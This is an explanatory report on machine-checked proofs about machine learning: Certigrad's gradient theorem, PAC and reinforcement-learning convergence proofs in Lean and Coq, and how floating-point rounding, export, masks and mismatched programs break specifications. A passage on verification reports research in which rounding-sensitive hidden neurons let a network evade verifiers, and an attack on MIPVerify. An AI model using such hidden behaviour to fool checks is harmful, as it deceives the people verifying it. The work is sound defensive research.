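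A function called E turns a description into a rule for expected values, and one called run turns it into a sampling procedure. For the example they give:

```
E(description, f)    =  ∫ p(x) · f(x, x²) dx
run(description, s)  =  use the random number generator s to draw x;
                        return (x, x²) and the generator's new state
```

The first line is the expected cost when f is the cost, x², and the expected output of backpropagation when f is (x − θ)·x². Both sides of the specification therefore refer to the same distribution, and the sampler comes from the same description.

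The agreement depends on the built-in distributions. Each pairs a density with a sampling procedure, and Selsam and colleagues assume that the two match. They could have constructed every distribution from uniform random numbers, but took common ones as given to save time. If the sampler for the normal distribution were faulty, the theorem would still hold but the gradients would be wrong.

### Proving a slow program, then a fast one

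Selsam and colleagues started the proof as soon as they had drafted the specification, using a placeholder backpropagation function that returned zero. For the two-node graph, this would have left them trying to prove 0 = 2θ, which shows that the function needs to return 2θ. When the proof required induction on some data structure, they made the program recurse over it. When it required a branch of the program to return something with a particular expected value, they worked backwards to an expression with that expected value. They ended up with the simplest program they could find that met the specification. It handled one parameter at a time and stored no intermediate results.

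Such a program is too slow for real models because it doesn't store results, so it repeats the same work many times. If a calculation splits into two routes and rejoins 20 times in a row, its graph has more than a million paths from one end to the other, and the program may follow each one separately. If it stored the result for each node, it would need to visit each node only once.

Their second program stored intermediate results in this way, a technique called memoization, and computed the gradients for many parameters together. They proved that it always returned the same values as the slow program, so the theorem that the slow program's average output was the true gradient also applied to it.

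This time they wrote the code first. It was short and simple, but it contained two errors, one conceptual and one syntactic. The attempted proof exposed both and showed how to fix them. The paper does not describe the errors, so it is unclear whether ordinary tests would have caught them.

Selsam and colleagues also finished the main proof before proving most of the lemmas it relied on. When they later proved these lemmas, they found that a few needed extra conditions, but they found no further errors in the program. They conclude that developers could get much of the benefit from an incomplete proof. They found that the method substantially increased their workload but demanded less concentration, because Lean kept track of how the parts of the system fitted together.

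### Changing a model without changing its objective

Certigrad's demonstration model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images. Its encoder turns an image into the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The program draws a random code from that distribution, and the decoder produces a reconstruction of the image from the code. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution.

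The simplest version of this model gives very noisy gradients, so researchers normally rewrite it by hand into an equivalent model whose gradients are less noisy. Selsam and colleagues programmed two such rewrites and proved that both preserve the objective.

One of them replaces the random estimate of the KL penalty with an exact formula. For a single coordinate of the code, this is:

```
KL = ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)
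```

People often make mistakes when deriving formulas like this by hand. The paper's example is a programmer who needs the average, under the encoder's distribution, of the log density of a standard normal. For one coordinate the correct formula is −½(σ² + μ² + log 2π), but the programmer writes −μ² instead of +μ² inside the parentheses. The two formulas agree when μ = 0, but at μ = 1 and σ = 1 the correct one gives about −1.92 and the mistaken one about −0.92. The programmer notices only that the plots look disappointing, and spends a while ruling out other explanations.

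The other rewrite, called reparameterization, draws the random numbers from a distribution that doesn't depend on the parameters. To sample x from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes x = μ + σε. In the two-node example, x becomes θ + ε, an ordinary function of θ, so backpropagation can differentiate the cost directly to get 2x. The draws x = 1.5 and x = 0.5 give estimates of 3 and 1. At θ = 1 the average is still 2, but the variance falls from 30 to 4.

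Selsam and colleagues proved that the new model has the same objective as the old one. They did not prove that its gradients are less noisy, although this is usually true. Schulman and colleagues note that the noise of the original kind of estimate tends to grow with the number of random variables, which makes reparameterization attractive for large models. They add that reparameterization can do badly when the cost function is very rough, as in long simulations where a tiny change early on has large effects later.

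### Conditions that each model must meet

The original specification was false because some graphs violate it. Selsam and colleagues discovered this when the proof got stuck. They added two conditions while proving the simple program correct and another two when they replaced their unsound axioms with sound ones. The final theorem applies only to graphs that meet all four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A graph that fails it |
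|---|---|---|
| WellFormed | Every node has its own identifier and every leaf holds a single number | Two nodes have the same identifier |
| GradsExist | The nodes that backpropagation has to differentiate are differentiable whatever the random draws | x = θ + ε with cost max(0, x), which has no derivative at x = 0 |
| IntegralsExist | Every integral in the theorem exists | x is normal with variance 1 and the cost is exp(x²), whose average is infinite |
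| CanDiffUnderInts | The gradient of each integral in the expected cost equals the integral of the gradient | x = θ + ε with a cost of 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise |

The last of these graphs can produce a wrong gradient without any warning. At θ = 0, raising θ makes a positive x more likely, and the expected cost rises at a rate of about 0.399. But for every draw except x = 0 exactly, a small enough change in θ leaves the cost at 0 or at 1, so the derivative is 0. At x = 0 the derivative doesn't exist. A program that averages these derivatives therefore reports a gradient of 0. The same graph also fails GradsExist. Before reparameterization, when x was a random node with mean θ, the estimate (x − θ) · c would have averaged the correct 0.399. So a rewrite can preserve the objective exactly and still produce a model to which the gradient theorem does not apply.

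Some of the excluded models would still give a gradient estimate that is right on average. One example is the cost max(0, x), the ReLU function common in neural networks. It lacks a derivative only at x = 0, and a normal draw equals 0 with probability zero. Schulman and colleagues observe that for this kind of estimate it is enough for the cost to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Certigrad's stricter condition simplifies the proof but excludes such models. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a later project, includes ReLU, but its gradient proof covers only the points where the function is smooth. At other points, Lean's derivative defaults to 0, while the generated code follows the usual engineering convention.

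Certigrad's backpropagation program will run even on a graph that doesn't meet the conditions, so the user has to prove that the graph meets them. No algorithm can decide some of the conditions for every graph, but in practice most machine learning models satisfy them for simple reasons. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic program that looks for those reasons and assembles a proof. It succeeded on the variational autoencoder after both rewrites.

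Other software for probabilistic models has the same problem. A common method has the user write a simple distribution as a program, called a guide, and then fits it to the distribution that a model implies. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021) gives an example in which the model always draws a positive value for x, while the guide draws x from a normal distribution and can produce negative values. Because the model rules those values out, the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite, and even a verified optimiser would have nothing sensible to minimise.

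### Training on handwritten digits

To test whether a verified system could be practical, Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train their variational autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The encoder and decoder had two layers each. They also trained the same model in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, with the same optimisation procedure, and ran both systems on 2 CPU cores. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

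The difference in speed is small partly because Lean checks the proof once, during development, so the proof adds nothing to the running time. Most of the work in training is also multiplying matrices, which Certigrad hands to Eigen, an optimised C++ library. The experiment therefore mostly timed Eigen's code, which lay outside the proof, on a small model and without a graphics processor. It is good evidence that verification needn't slow a program down, but it can't show how much work it would take to verify the optimisations that large training systems use.

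### What the proof takes for granted

Using Eigen for the matrix operations left a gap in the proof. Selsam and colleagues had reasoned about their own definitions of these operations, and they assumed that Eigen's versions did the same thing. They did not verify Eigen or the C++ code that connects it to Lean. As in the softplus example, the theorem is also about real numbers, while the system uses floating-point numbers. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that this technically invalidates the specification, but they regard rounding errors as a separate and well-understood problem, which other researchers have shown how to tackle by proof.

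Selsam and colleagues had to write Certigrad's mathematical libraries from scratch in 2017. They assumed without proof the differentiation rules used in the softplus proof, and also that the real numbers exist with their usual properties and that an integration operator exists and behaves as expected.

Later projects can avoid most of these assumptions because mathlib, a large volunteer-built library of mathematics proved in Lean, now contains the calculus they need. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* uses mathlib to prove gradient theorems for a vision transformer, a modern image model, assuming only Lean's standard axioms. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) also prove a general theorem about backpropagation for the types of graph their system supports.

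### The grants behind the work

Selsam and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, names Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as the funders. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Kumar also records a separate award of $255,160 to Liang, one of Certigrad's three authors, for work on systems that detect their own failures. In *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff said they had become more concerned about proposals that were nominally about safety but in practice continued work the researchers would have done anyway. They did not say which proposals they meant.

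Correct gradients help a developer train any model, good or bad, so a better gradient program may not have much to do with safety. Alex Aiken at Stanford argued for verification in a related proposal, *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems* (2015), for which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* lists a recommended award of $100,813. He expected AI software to be complex, depend on advanced mathematics, and appear to work tolerably well despite many kinds of bug. Testing would then be nearly useless for finding those bugs, so developers would have to state the intended mathematical properties and prove them. Such proofs would help developers know what a system does, but they would contribute to safety only if the intended behavior is itself safe.

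Aiken proposed building certified programs for inference, which means updating beliefs from observations. He chose four algorithms and pointed out that each has its own notion of correctness and needs its own area of mathematics. The junction tree algorithm computes probabilities exactly, so its specification can be an equation, like Certigrad's. Gibbs sampling produces a series of random samples whose distribution only approaches the right one, so its specification has to describe a limit. Mean field searches for the best approximation among distributions that treat the variables as independent, but may return one that is only better than similar distributions. Loopy belief propagation passes messages around a network that contains cycles, and on some networks the messages never converge, so its specification would also have to define which networks it is meant for.

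## Can the guarantee that a system learns be proved by machine?

A program can compute every gradient correctly and still fail to learn. Suppose it has to minimise the loss w², whose gradient is 2w, and at each step it subtracts 1.1 times the gradient from w. Each step then multiplies w by 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. Starting from 1, w becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and the loss grows without limit. If the program subtracted 0.1 times the gradient instead, each step would multiply w by 0.8 and the loss would fall towards zero. A gradient theorem like Certigrad's holds for both programs, so distinguishing them requires a convergence theorem.

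A program that converges may still have memorised its training examples, so proving that it learns also requires theorems about its error on new data. Researchers have machine-checked both kinds of theorem, mostly for systems much simpler than a large neural network.

### Learning a threshold from examples

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard guarantee about new data, which theorists call probably approximately correct, or PAC. It promises that a learner with enough independent examples will probably (with probability at least 1 − δ) be approximately correct (wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases):

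```
if n ≥ g(ε, δ):    Pr[ error of the learned classifier ≤ ε ]  ≥  1 − δ
```

The number of examples, g(ε, δ), must be enough for every distribution of the data and every true rule in the class under study.

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) proves such a guarantee in Lean for classifiers with a single threshold. In its example, patients have a disease if the level of some protein in their blood is at or below an unknown threshold t. A scientist measures the level in n randomly chosen patients, finds out which of them are ill, and uses the highest level among the ill patients as her estimate t̂, or 0 if none are ill.

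Her estimate can't exceed t, so she misclassifies only patients whose levels lie between t̂ and t. If at most a fraction ε of the population is ill, her error is at most ε whatever the sample. Otherwise, mark off an interval from some point θ up to t that contains exactly a fraction ε of the population. If at least one sampled patient falls in this interval, then so does t̂, and the patients between t̂ and t make up at most ε of the population. The error can exceed ε only if all n patients miss the interval:

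```
Pr[ error > ε ]  ≤  (1 − ε)^n  ≤  δ      whenever   n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)
```

For an error tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives 4.605/0.0513 = 89.8, so 90 patients are enough. Halving the error tolerance raises the number to 182, while dividing the failure probability by ten raises it only to 135. Tassarotti and colleagues' theorem subtracts 1 from the formula, apparently because their Lean vectors of index n hold n + 1 examples.

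### What the textbook proof left out

The argument above wrongly assumes that an interval containing exactly a fraction ε of the population always exists. Tassarotti and colleagues found this mistake in two standard textbooks. Suppose the test returns only 0 or 1, each for half the population, with t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. An interval ending at 0.5 contains half the population if it includes 0 and nobody if it doesn't, so no choice of θ gives a quarter.

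The repair is to define θ as the supremum (least upper bound) of the points d for which the interval from d to t contains at least a fraction ε of the population. The interval from θ to t, including θ, then contains at least ε of the population, so a sample is likely enough to fall in it. Excluding θ, the interval contains at most ε, so the error stays small when a sample does fall in the full interval. In the example, θ is 0.

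The theorem is true, and both textbooks later prove it correctly by more general methods. An errata list had already pointed out the mistake. But a third textbook, which defines θ correctly, describes its properties as "not hard to see", and proving them was the hardest part of the Lean proof. The overlooked case matters in practice because a computer can store only finitely many different test results, so the data a running program receives always have a distribution with jumps.

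Informal proofs also usually skip the question of measurability. On the real line, probability theory assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called measurable sets. A rigorous proof has to show that every event it mentions is measurable and that the learner is a measurable function of its examples. Some important results in learning theory fail without such conditions. Tassarotti and colleagues had their learner return a number, the threshold, rather than a classifier, because there is no standard way to assign probabilities to sets of arbitrary classifiers.

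The theorem is about an abstract algorithm that compares exact real numbers, but comparing floating-point numbers involves no rounding, so a working program would stay unusually close to it. Extending the result to neural networks would be much harder, because the proof assumes that some threshold classifies everyone perfectly and depends on knowing exactly where the learner's mistakes must lie.

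### Turning random programs into ordinary functions

The threshold learner makes no random choices, so only its examples are random. Tassarotti and colleagues described the sampling by chaining together steps that draw a value and pass it on, much as Certigrad does. Each link in the chain adds an integral, and Lean can't simplify integrals automatically. The learner itself was an ordinary function, and working on it convinced the researchers that they should use ordinary functions wherever possible.

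*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a tool that separates a program's randomness from the rest of it. The tool replaces every random draw with a calculation on numbers between 0 and 1 that the program receives at the start. This reparameterization is meant to make proofs easier, whereas Certigrad's developers used reparameterization to make gradients less noisy. For example, a program might pick a selection rate θ at random and then select a job candidate with probability θ. The translated version receives two uniform random numbers, u₁ and u₂, sets θ = u₁, and can select the candidate whenever u₂ ≤ θ. The tool also writes the proof that the translated program is a measurable function.

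Tristan and colleagues' main example comes from American employment guidelines. If a protected group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the majority's, regulators can treat this as evidence of discrimination. A statistical test for such cases needs a model of a fair process. The model in the example draws the minority's selection rate φ from between 0.8θ and 1, where θ is the majority's rate. They proved in Lean that a minority candidate's chance of selection is then at least 0.8 times a majority candidate's. They fixed θ and compared the real candidate with an imaginary one whose selection rate is exactly 0.8θ, selecting each if the same random number u is no greater than that candidate's rate. Whenever u ≤ 0.8θ, u ≤ φ as well, so it follows without any probability theory that every input that selects the imaginary candidate also selects the real one.

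Unlike the threshold theorem, this one starts from a runnable program, written in a small language based on the Python library Pyro. But the theorem is about the program's Lean translation, so we have to trust the translator. Tristan and colleagues expect the translation to make large programs with complicated loops harder to understand. For neural network training, they suggest translating only the gradient calculation inside each step.

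### Guarantees for richer models

A PAC-style bound for any finite set F of models follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which also covered the headline experiment. In its usual form, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every model in F is at most ε above its error on the training examples, provided that

```
n  ≥  ( ln |F| + ln(1/δ) ) / (2ε²)
```

Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound of this type in Coq, as part of a system called MLCert. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) report in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* that Bagnall and Stewart used it to certify the performance of small neural networks. Tristan and colleagues add that these networks had quantized weights, meaning each could take only a few values. They also say that the proof covers only discrete distributions and assumes two standard inequalities as axioms.

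The bound covers every model in F at once, so it holds however the training program chose the weights, and nobody has to verify that program. But the number of examples it requires grows with the number of weights. Each 16-bit weight adds 16 · ln 2, or about 11.1, to ln |F|. At ε = 0.05, the formula requires about 2,200 independent examples per weight, far more than developers of large models have.

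MLCert also covers the much more favourable case of a separate test set. If training has fixed the model before anyone draws the test examples, F contains only one model. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 922 test examples are then enough, however many weights the network has. The theorem can apply to large networks, as long as the test examples are independent and resemble the cases the model will handle in use. But it only certifies a model that has already done well on the test, and gives no assurance beforehand that training will produce one.

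If the weights can be any real numbers, F is infinite and the formula is useless. Sonoda and colleagues proved a bound in Lean that replaces the number of models with their Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well they can match random noise. For examples x₁ to xₙ, flip a coin n times to get random signs σ₁ to σₙ, each +1 or −1, and find the model f whose outputs agree or disagree with the signs most strongly:

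```
R  =  average over signs and samples of   sup over f in F of  | (1/n) · Σ σₖ · f(xₖ) |
```

If every output lies between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of every f over the sample is close to its true average:

```
gap  ≤  2R + b · √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n )
```

If f is a model's loss, the gap is the difference between training loss and expected loss on new data. Sonoda and colleagues proved that R is at most 1/√n when the loss is linear in the weights and the weight and input vectors each have length at most 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is then at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, regardless of the number of weights.

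The bound is less helpful for a network that can fit any labels, as many large ones can. If the network outputs +1 or −1 and can match every pattern of signs, R is 1 and the bound exceeds 2. Two averages of +1s and −1s can never differ by more than 2, so the theorem is true but gives a developer no information.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, built a larger Lean library of such theory. People designed the proof strategies, and AI agents carried them out. The library includes error rates for least-squares regression, which fits a model by minimising squared errors. Like Sonoda and colleagues' library, it covers abstract classes of functions, not training programs.

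Both projects found conditions that textbooks leave unstated. For example, the largest gap over infinitely many models may not be measurable. Sonoda and colleagues solved this by showing that a countable selection of models has the same largest gap if outputs vary continuously with the weights and a few other conditions hold. They found no standard text that states all these conditions in one place.

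### Why value iteration converges

In reinforcement learning, one wants to prove that the system ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states and actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that transition. Let V*(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s under the best policy, with discount factor γ. Value iteration, one of the oldest ways to find V*, starts from any guess V₀ and repeats one update:

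```
V_{n+1}(s)  =  max over a of  Σ_{s′} T(s,a,s′) · ( R(s,a,s′) + γ · V_n(s′) )
```

The update leaves V* unchanged, because the best plan consists of the best action now followed by the best plan afterwards. To see how quickly other guesses approach V*, let D be the largest difference between V_n and V* in any state, and apply the update to both. For a given action the rewards are the same in both calculations, so they cancel. The remaining difference is γ times an average of differences that are each at most D, so it is at most γD. Choosing the best action can't increase it, since if two lists differ by at most γD in every position, so do their largest entries. Therefore:

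```
max over s of |V_{n+1}(s) − V*(s)|   ≤   γ · max over s of |V_n(s) − V*(s)|
```

At γ = 0.9, the error falls at least a hundredfold in 44 steps, because 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. At γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps to guarantee the same reduction.

The simplest example has one state and a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Starting from 0, value iteration gives 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and the error falls from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Programs commonly stop when the values barely change, but in this example the remaining error is always nine times the latest change. A program that stopped at a change just under 0.01 would still be wrong by almost 0.09.

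In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) formalized this convergence argument in Coq. They did the same for policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to a better one. Policy iteration must stop because the number of policies is finite and no switch makes the policy worse. Since real programs run for a limited time, they also proved that n steps of value iteration give the exact optimum for a process that lasts n steps. Their example is a turtle that collects stars on a five-by-five grid and moves opposite to the intended direction a quarter of the time. They proved in Coq that the turtle's world is a Markov decision process, so all the theorems apply to it.

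Vajjha and colleagues wanted to remove the learning algorithm from the trusted base of safety-critical systems. CertRL is a first step, since its theorems are about exact real numbers, not a floating-point program. Value iteration also requires knowing every transition probability in advance and storing a value for every state, which is feasible for a turtle on 25 squares but not for a system that takes in images or text.

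### Learning from experience

Q-learning does not need to know the transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s, and adjusts it after each experience:

```
q(s,a)  ←  q(s,a) + α · ( r + γ · max over b of q(s′,b) − q(s,a) )
```

Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward r is 1 and the best estimate in the next state is 8. With γ = 0.9, the new experience gives an estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. A step size α of 0.1 moves the current estimate a tenth of the way there, to 5.32.

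Proving that these estimates converge is harder than for value iteration, because every update is noisy and each experience depends on the one before. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists several published failures in this area. A major result in one peer-reviewed paper was entirely wrong, according to its erratum, and the first edition of a well-known textbook had a major gap.

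Researchers using Isabelle had formalized Markov decision processes and procedures such as value iteration, but not Q-learning. In 2024 Mark Chevallier proved Dvoretzky's theorem, a general convergence result for noisy updates, and believed this brought the proof for Q-learning very close. Shangtong Zhang disagrees. Dvoretzky's theorem applies only if the step sizes used for each state and action add up to infinity, so a proof for Q-learning must also show that the learner returns to every combination often enough.

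Zhang completed a proof in Lean that the system's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a fixed policy for choosing actions while learning. This policy must be able to get from any combination of state and action to any other, without being locked into a regular cycle. The step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

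The proof tracks a quantity z that behaves like the squared distance between the estimates and the optimal values. On average, z shrinks at each stage apart from a small amount of noise:

```
E[ z_{m+1} | past ]  ≤  (1 − T_m) · z_m + C · T_m²
```

Here T_m is proportional to the step size and C is a constant. By a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund, z tends to zero if the sum of the T_m is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The infinite sum lets the estimates move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die away. Successive experiences depend on each other, so Zhang groups them into blocks and applies this argument from block to block. One equation about averages given the past, which a mathematician would accept immediately, took about 1,000 lines of Lean to prove, or a tenth of the project.

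The theorem describes an idealised sequence of exact real numbers, not a program, and it doesn't say how long convergence takes. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof, but constant step sizes would need a different theorem, since their squares add up to infinity. Zhang also proved convergence for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates a policy's value as a weighted sum of features instead of storing a value for every state. A weighted sum is still much simpler than a neural network. Zhang expects the framework to need major changes to cover policies that change during learning, including policy gradient methods, which developers widely use to train language models.

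### Should theory papers come with Lean proofs?

Some theorists study simplified models that share particular difficulties with neural networks. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, the tree tensor network. It combines its inputs through a tree of operations, each of which is linear in every input separately, as multiplying x by y is. Training can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Furman and colleagues prove that if the network can represent its target exactly, no weights give a lower loss than a local minimum that meets a certain minimum-norm condition. They also prove that wherever the gradient is zero but the loss is not minimal, the network is using less than its full capacity.

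Even so, training can be extremely slow. Parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s among some of the inputs is odd, are easy for these networks to represent but very hard to learn by gradient descent. For the parity of n inputs, Furman and colleagues found a half-learned solution where moving the weights a small distance d lowers the loss by at most a constant times d^(n/2+1). With 20 inputs and d = 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻¹¹. So training could make almost no progress even with perfect gradients and no bad local minima.

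Claude and GPT models wrote Lean proofs of the two central theorems, though not of the parity result. Furman and colleagues checked that the formal statements matched the paper's, but did not read the proofs line by line. The work uncovered no major flaws but did expose one missed case. When the target is zero everywhere, a step in the original proof would have produced a network with connections of size zero. Furman and colleagues added an argument to cover this case.

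They propose that self-contained results about simplified models should increasingly come with Lean proofs, now that AI systems can write many of them. Later researchers could then reuse the definitions and compare assumptions directly. The proposal has limits. In their own paper, they left out a corollary that relies on advanced geometry they considered beyond the project's scope.

The history of the subject supports them. Expert readers missed the errors in the flawed textbook proof and the retracted reinforcement learning result, and a proof assistant would have rejected both. But most of the mistakes that formalization has exposed in these projects were repairable gaps in the proofs of true theorems. The larger doubt about learning theory is whether its assumptions fit real networks, which Furman and colleagues acknowledge only experiments can settle. Writing proofs in Lean can help the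 experimenters because it requires theorists to state every assumption explicitly.

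## Why do running systems depart from their specification?

The convergence theorem for Q-learning, like Certigrad's gradient theorem, is about exact real numbers. Training software uses floating-point numbers instead. The 32-bit kind keeps 24 binary digits. That is enough to store every whole number up to 16,777,216, but near 100 million the storable numbers are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and rearranging a sum can change the answer:

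```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

Addition of real numbers is associative, so a proof about real numbers can regroup a sum without changing the total. On a computer, regrouping can change the total, and programmers rarely specify the grouping.

### How parallel hardware chooses the order

A graphics processor adds up a long list by splitting it among many parallel threads and combining their subtotals. Suppose the list is 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000, 1. The exact total is 2.

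| How the processor groups the list | Result in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|
| One thread, from left to right | 1 |
| Two threads, one for each half of the list | 0 |
| Two threads, taking alternate entries | 2 |

The grouping depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. It can also change from run to run. In some programs each thread adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing, and the same program can give different results on the same data. For this reason, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a deployed network as a function that returns a set of possible outputs for each input.

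The differences are usually in the last few digits. They matter when the outcome depends on those digits, such as when two classes have nearly equal scores.

### A robustness proof undone by rounding

An image classifier is robust at a given image if it assigns the same label to every image within a small distance of it. A verifier can try to prove this by finding the smallest margin among those images, where the margin is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. If the smallest margin is above zero, all of those images get the same label.

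Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a verifier of this kind, MIPVerify, using networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They first darkened a natural image to the point where the verifier still certified the network as robust, but would not have if the brightness had been scaled down by a further ten-millionth. Next they used the verifier to find the image with the smallest margin in the certified neighbourhood. Finally they tried random changes to patches of that image, of at most two ten-millionths per pixel, searching for ones that lowered the margin as the real software computed it. Rounding errors made the computed margin fluctuate, and the search continued until it fell below zero and the network put an image from the certified neighbourhood in a different class.

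Different methods of computing the same network layer round differently, so Jia and Rinard had to search separately for each one.

MIPVerify also calculates in floating point. Szász and colleagues explain that a verifier with exact arithmetic wouldn't solve the problem, because it would prove something about the real-number network, which nobody runs. They demonstrated the difference by building networks that detect how a computer does its arithmetic. A neuron whose weights add up to 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, for instance, outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Another neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. Added in that order, the answer is 512, but if 2²⁴ comes first, 32-bit rounding loses every 1 and the answer is 0.

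They connected detectors like these to a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy, so that the wrong signal made it give wrong answers. One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version, which was sensitive to order, scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, handled one image at a time, and 98.11% when it handled ten. None of the ten verifier set-ups they tested reliably detected the hidden behaviour that depended on the number format.

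These figures show what a saboteur could hide from a verifier, not what rounding does to an ordinary network. Jia and Rinard also had to search for their images. Without an attacker, the danger is mostly limited to inputs already close to a boundary between classes.

The property worth proving is a stronger one:

```
for every storable input x near x₀,
and every output z that the machine could produce for x:    margin(z) ≥ 0
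```

If the machine always adds in one known order, a verifier can follow that order, round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, and get a correct answer. If the order varies, the verifier has to allow for the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method is likely to exist. Both papers mention running networks on whole numbers or fixed-point numbers instead. Barring overflow, adding these involves no rounding, so the order makes no difference. TorchLean, which George and colleagues built, at least makes the number format an explicit part of each definition.

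### Exported copies and compiler rewrites

Developers usually write and train a network in a library such as PyTorch, then export it to another format so that a verifier can examine it or a different machine can run it. One export method, tracing, runs the program once on a sample input and records the operations it performs. For example, if a program doubles positive inputs and returns 0 for the rest, tracing it with the input 5 records only the doubling, so the exported copy returns −6 for −3 instead of 0. George and colleagues add that exchange formats such as ONNX revise their sets of operations between versions, so the meaning of an exported file depends on which version the receiving software uses to interpret it.

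A compiler then rewrites the program to make it faster. It may merge operations, regroup sums or change the precision of some steps. Many of these rewrites would be exactly right for real numbers, so a proof about real numbers can't show which of them cause errors when the program runs. For example, a compiler that turned one formula for the softplus gradient, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), into the other, exp x/(1 + exp x), would preserve the function over the real numbers but bring back the error value for large x.

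### Masks and filler

Language models process texts in batches. The texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software adds filler to the shorter ones. A second input, the mask, marks the positions that the model should ignore. Mistakes in the mask rarely crash the program, but they can change its output. In the attention step, each position takes a weighted average of values from other positions. If two real words have the values 1 and 3 and equal weights, the average is 2. If the mask is missing and two filler positions with the value 0 get the same weight as the words, the average is 1.

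While a language model is being trained to predict the next word, a mask hides the words that come later. If the mask is off by one position, the model has access to the word it is supposed to predict. It learns to copy that word, and the training loss falls almost to zero. When people use the model to write, there is no next word to copy, so it produces nonsense.

A proof that a network with the wrong mask is robust can be valid, but it applies to a different computation from the one the developer intended. Two short specifications would rule out both masking mistakes without defining good writing. The first requires that adding filler never changes the output for the real words, and the second requires that the output at one position never depends on later positions.

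### One model, two programs

The software that runs a trained model often differs from the software that trained it. If the training program divides pixel values by 255 and the program in the finished product doesn't, the network receives inputs 255 times too large. Some networks also contain steps that should behave differently in training and in use. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and someone has to remember to disable it afterward.

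In reinforcement learning for language models the two programs can run side by side. One generates text quickly, and the other computes the gradients. Suppose the model chooses between answers A and B, and its one weight w sets the probability of A to p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Both answers earn a reward of 1, so nothing is gained by changing w and the true gradient is 0. The standard estimate multiplies the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen answer, which is 1 − p for A and −p for B. If rounding or some other difference makes the text generator choose A with probability q, the average estimate is:

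```
q · (1 − p)  −  (1 − q) · p   =   q − p
```

At p = 0.50 and q = 0.51, the push is 0.01. Nobody would notice that in a single noisy update, but if q stays above p, the pushes add up in the same direction and the model gradually becomes more likely to choose A, though there is no reason to favor A.

Certigrad prevents this kind of mismatch by deriving its sampler and its expected values from a single description. When there are two programs, a specification has to relate them. It could require q = p, which is hard to achieve when the programs round differently. Or it could require the training program to weight each sample's contribution by the training program's probability for the chosen answer divided by the generator's. In the example, the average estimate is then 0 for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

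### Why learning hides these faults

Faults in a training program can be harder to notice than faults in a payroll program, where a mistake gives someone the wrong pay. A faulty training program still produces a model, and the model is usually better at the end of training than at the start because learning compensates for the fault.

A program that fits a line y = wx + b to the points (1, 3) and (2, 4) should finish training with w = 1 and b = 2, which fits both points exactly. If a bug keeps b at 0, training instead raises w from 0 to 2.2, and the loss (the average squared error) falls from 12.5 to 0.4. A developer would see the loss drop by 97% and level off, as it does in a successful run. On real data, nobody knows in advance how low the loss should go, so the developer couldn't detect the bug from the loss alone.

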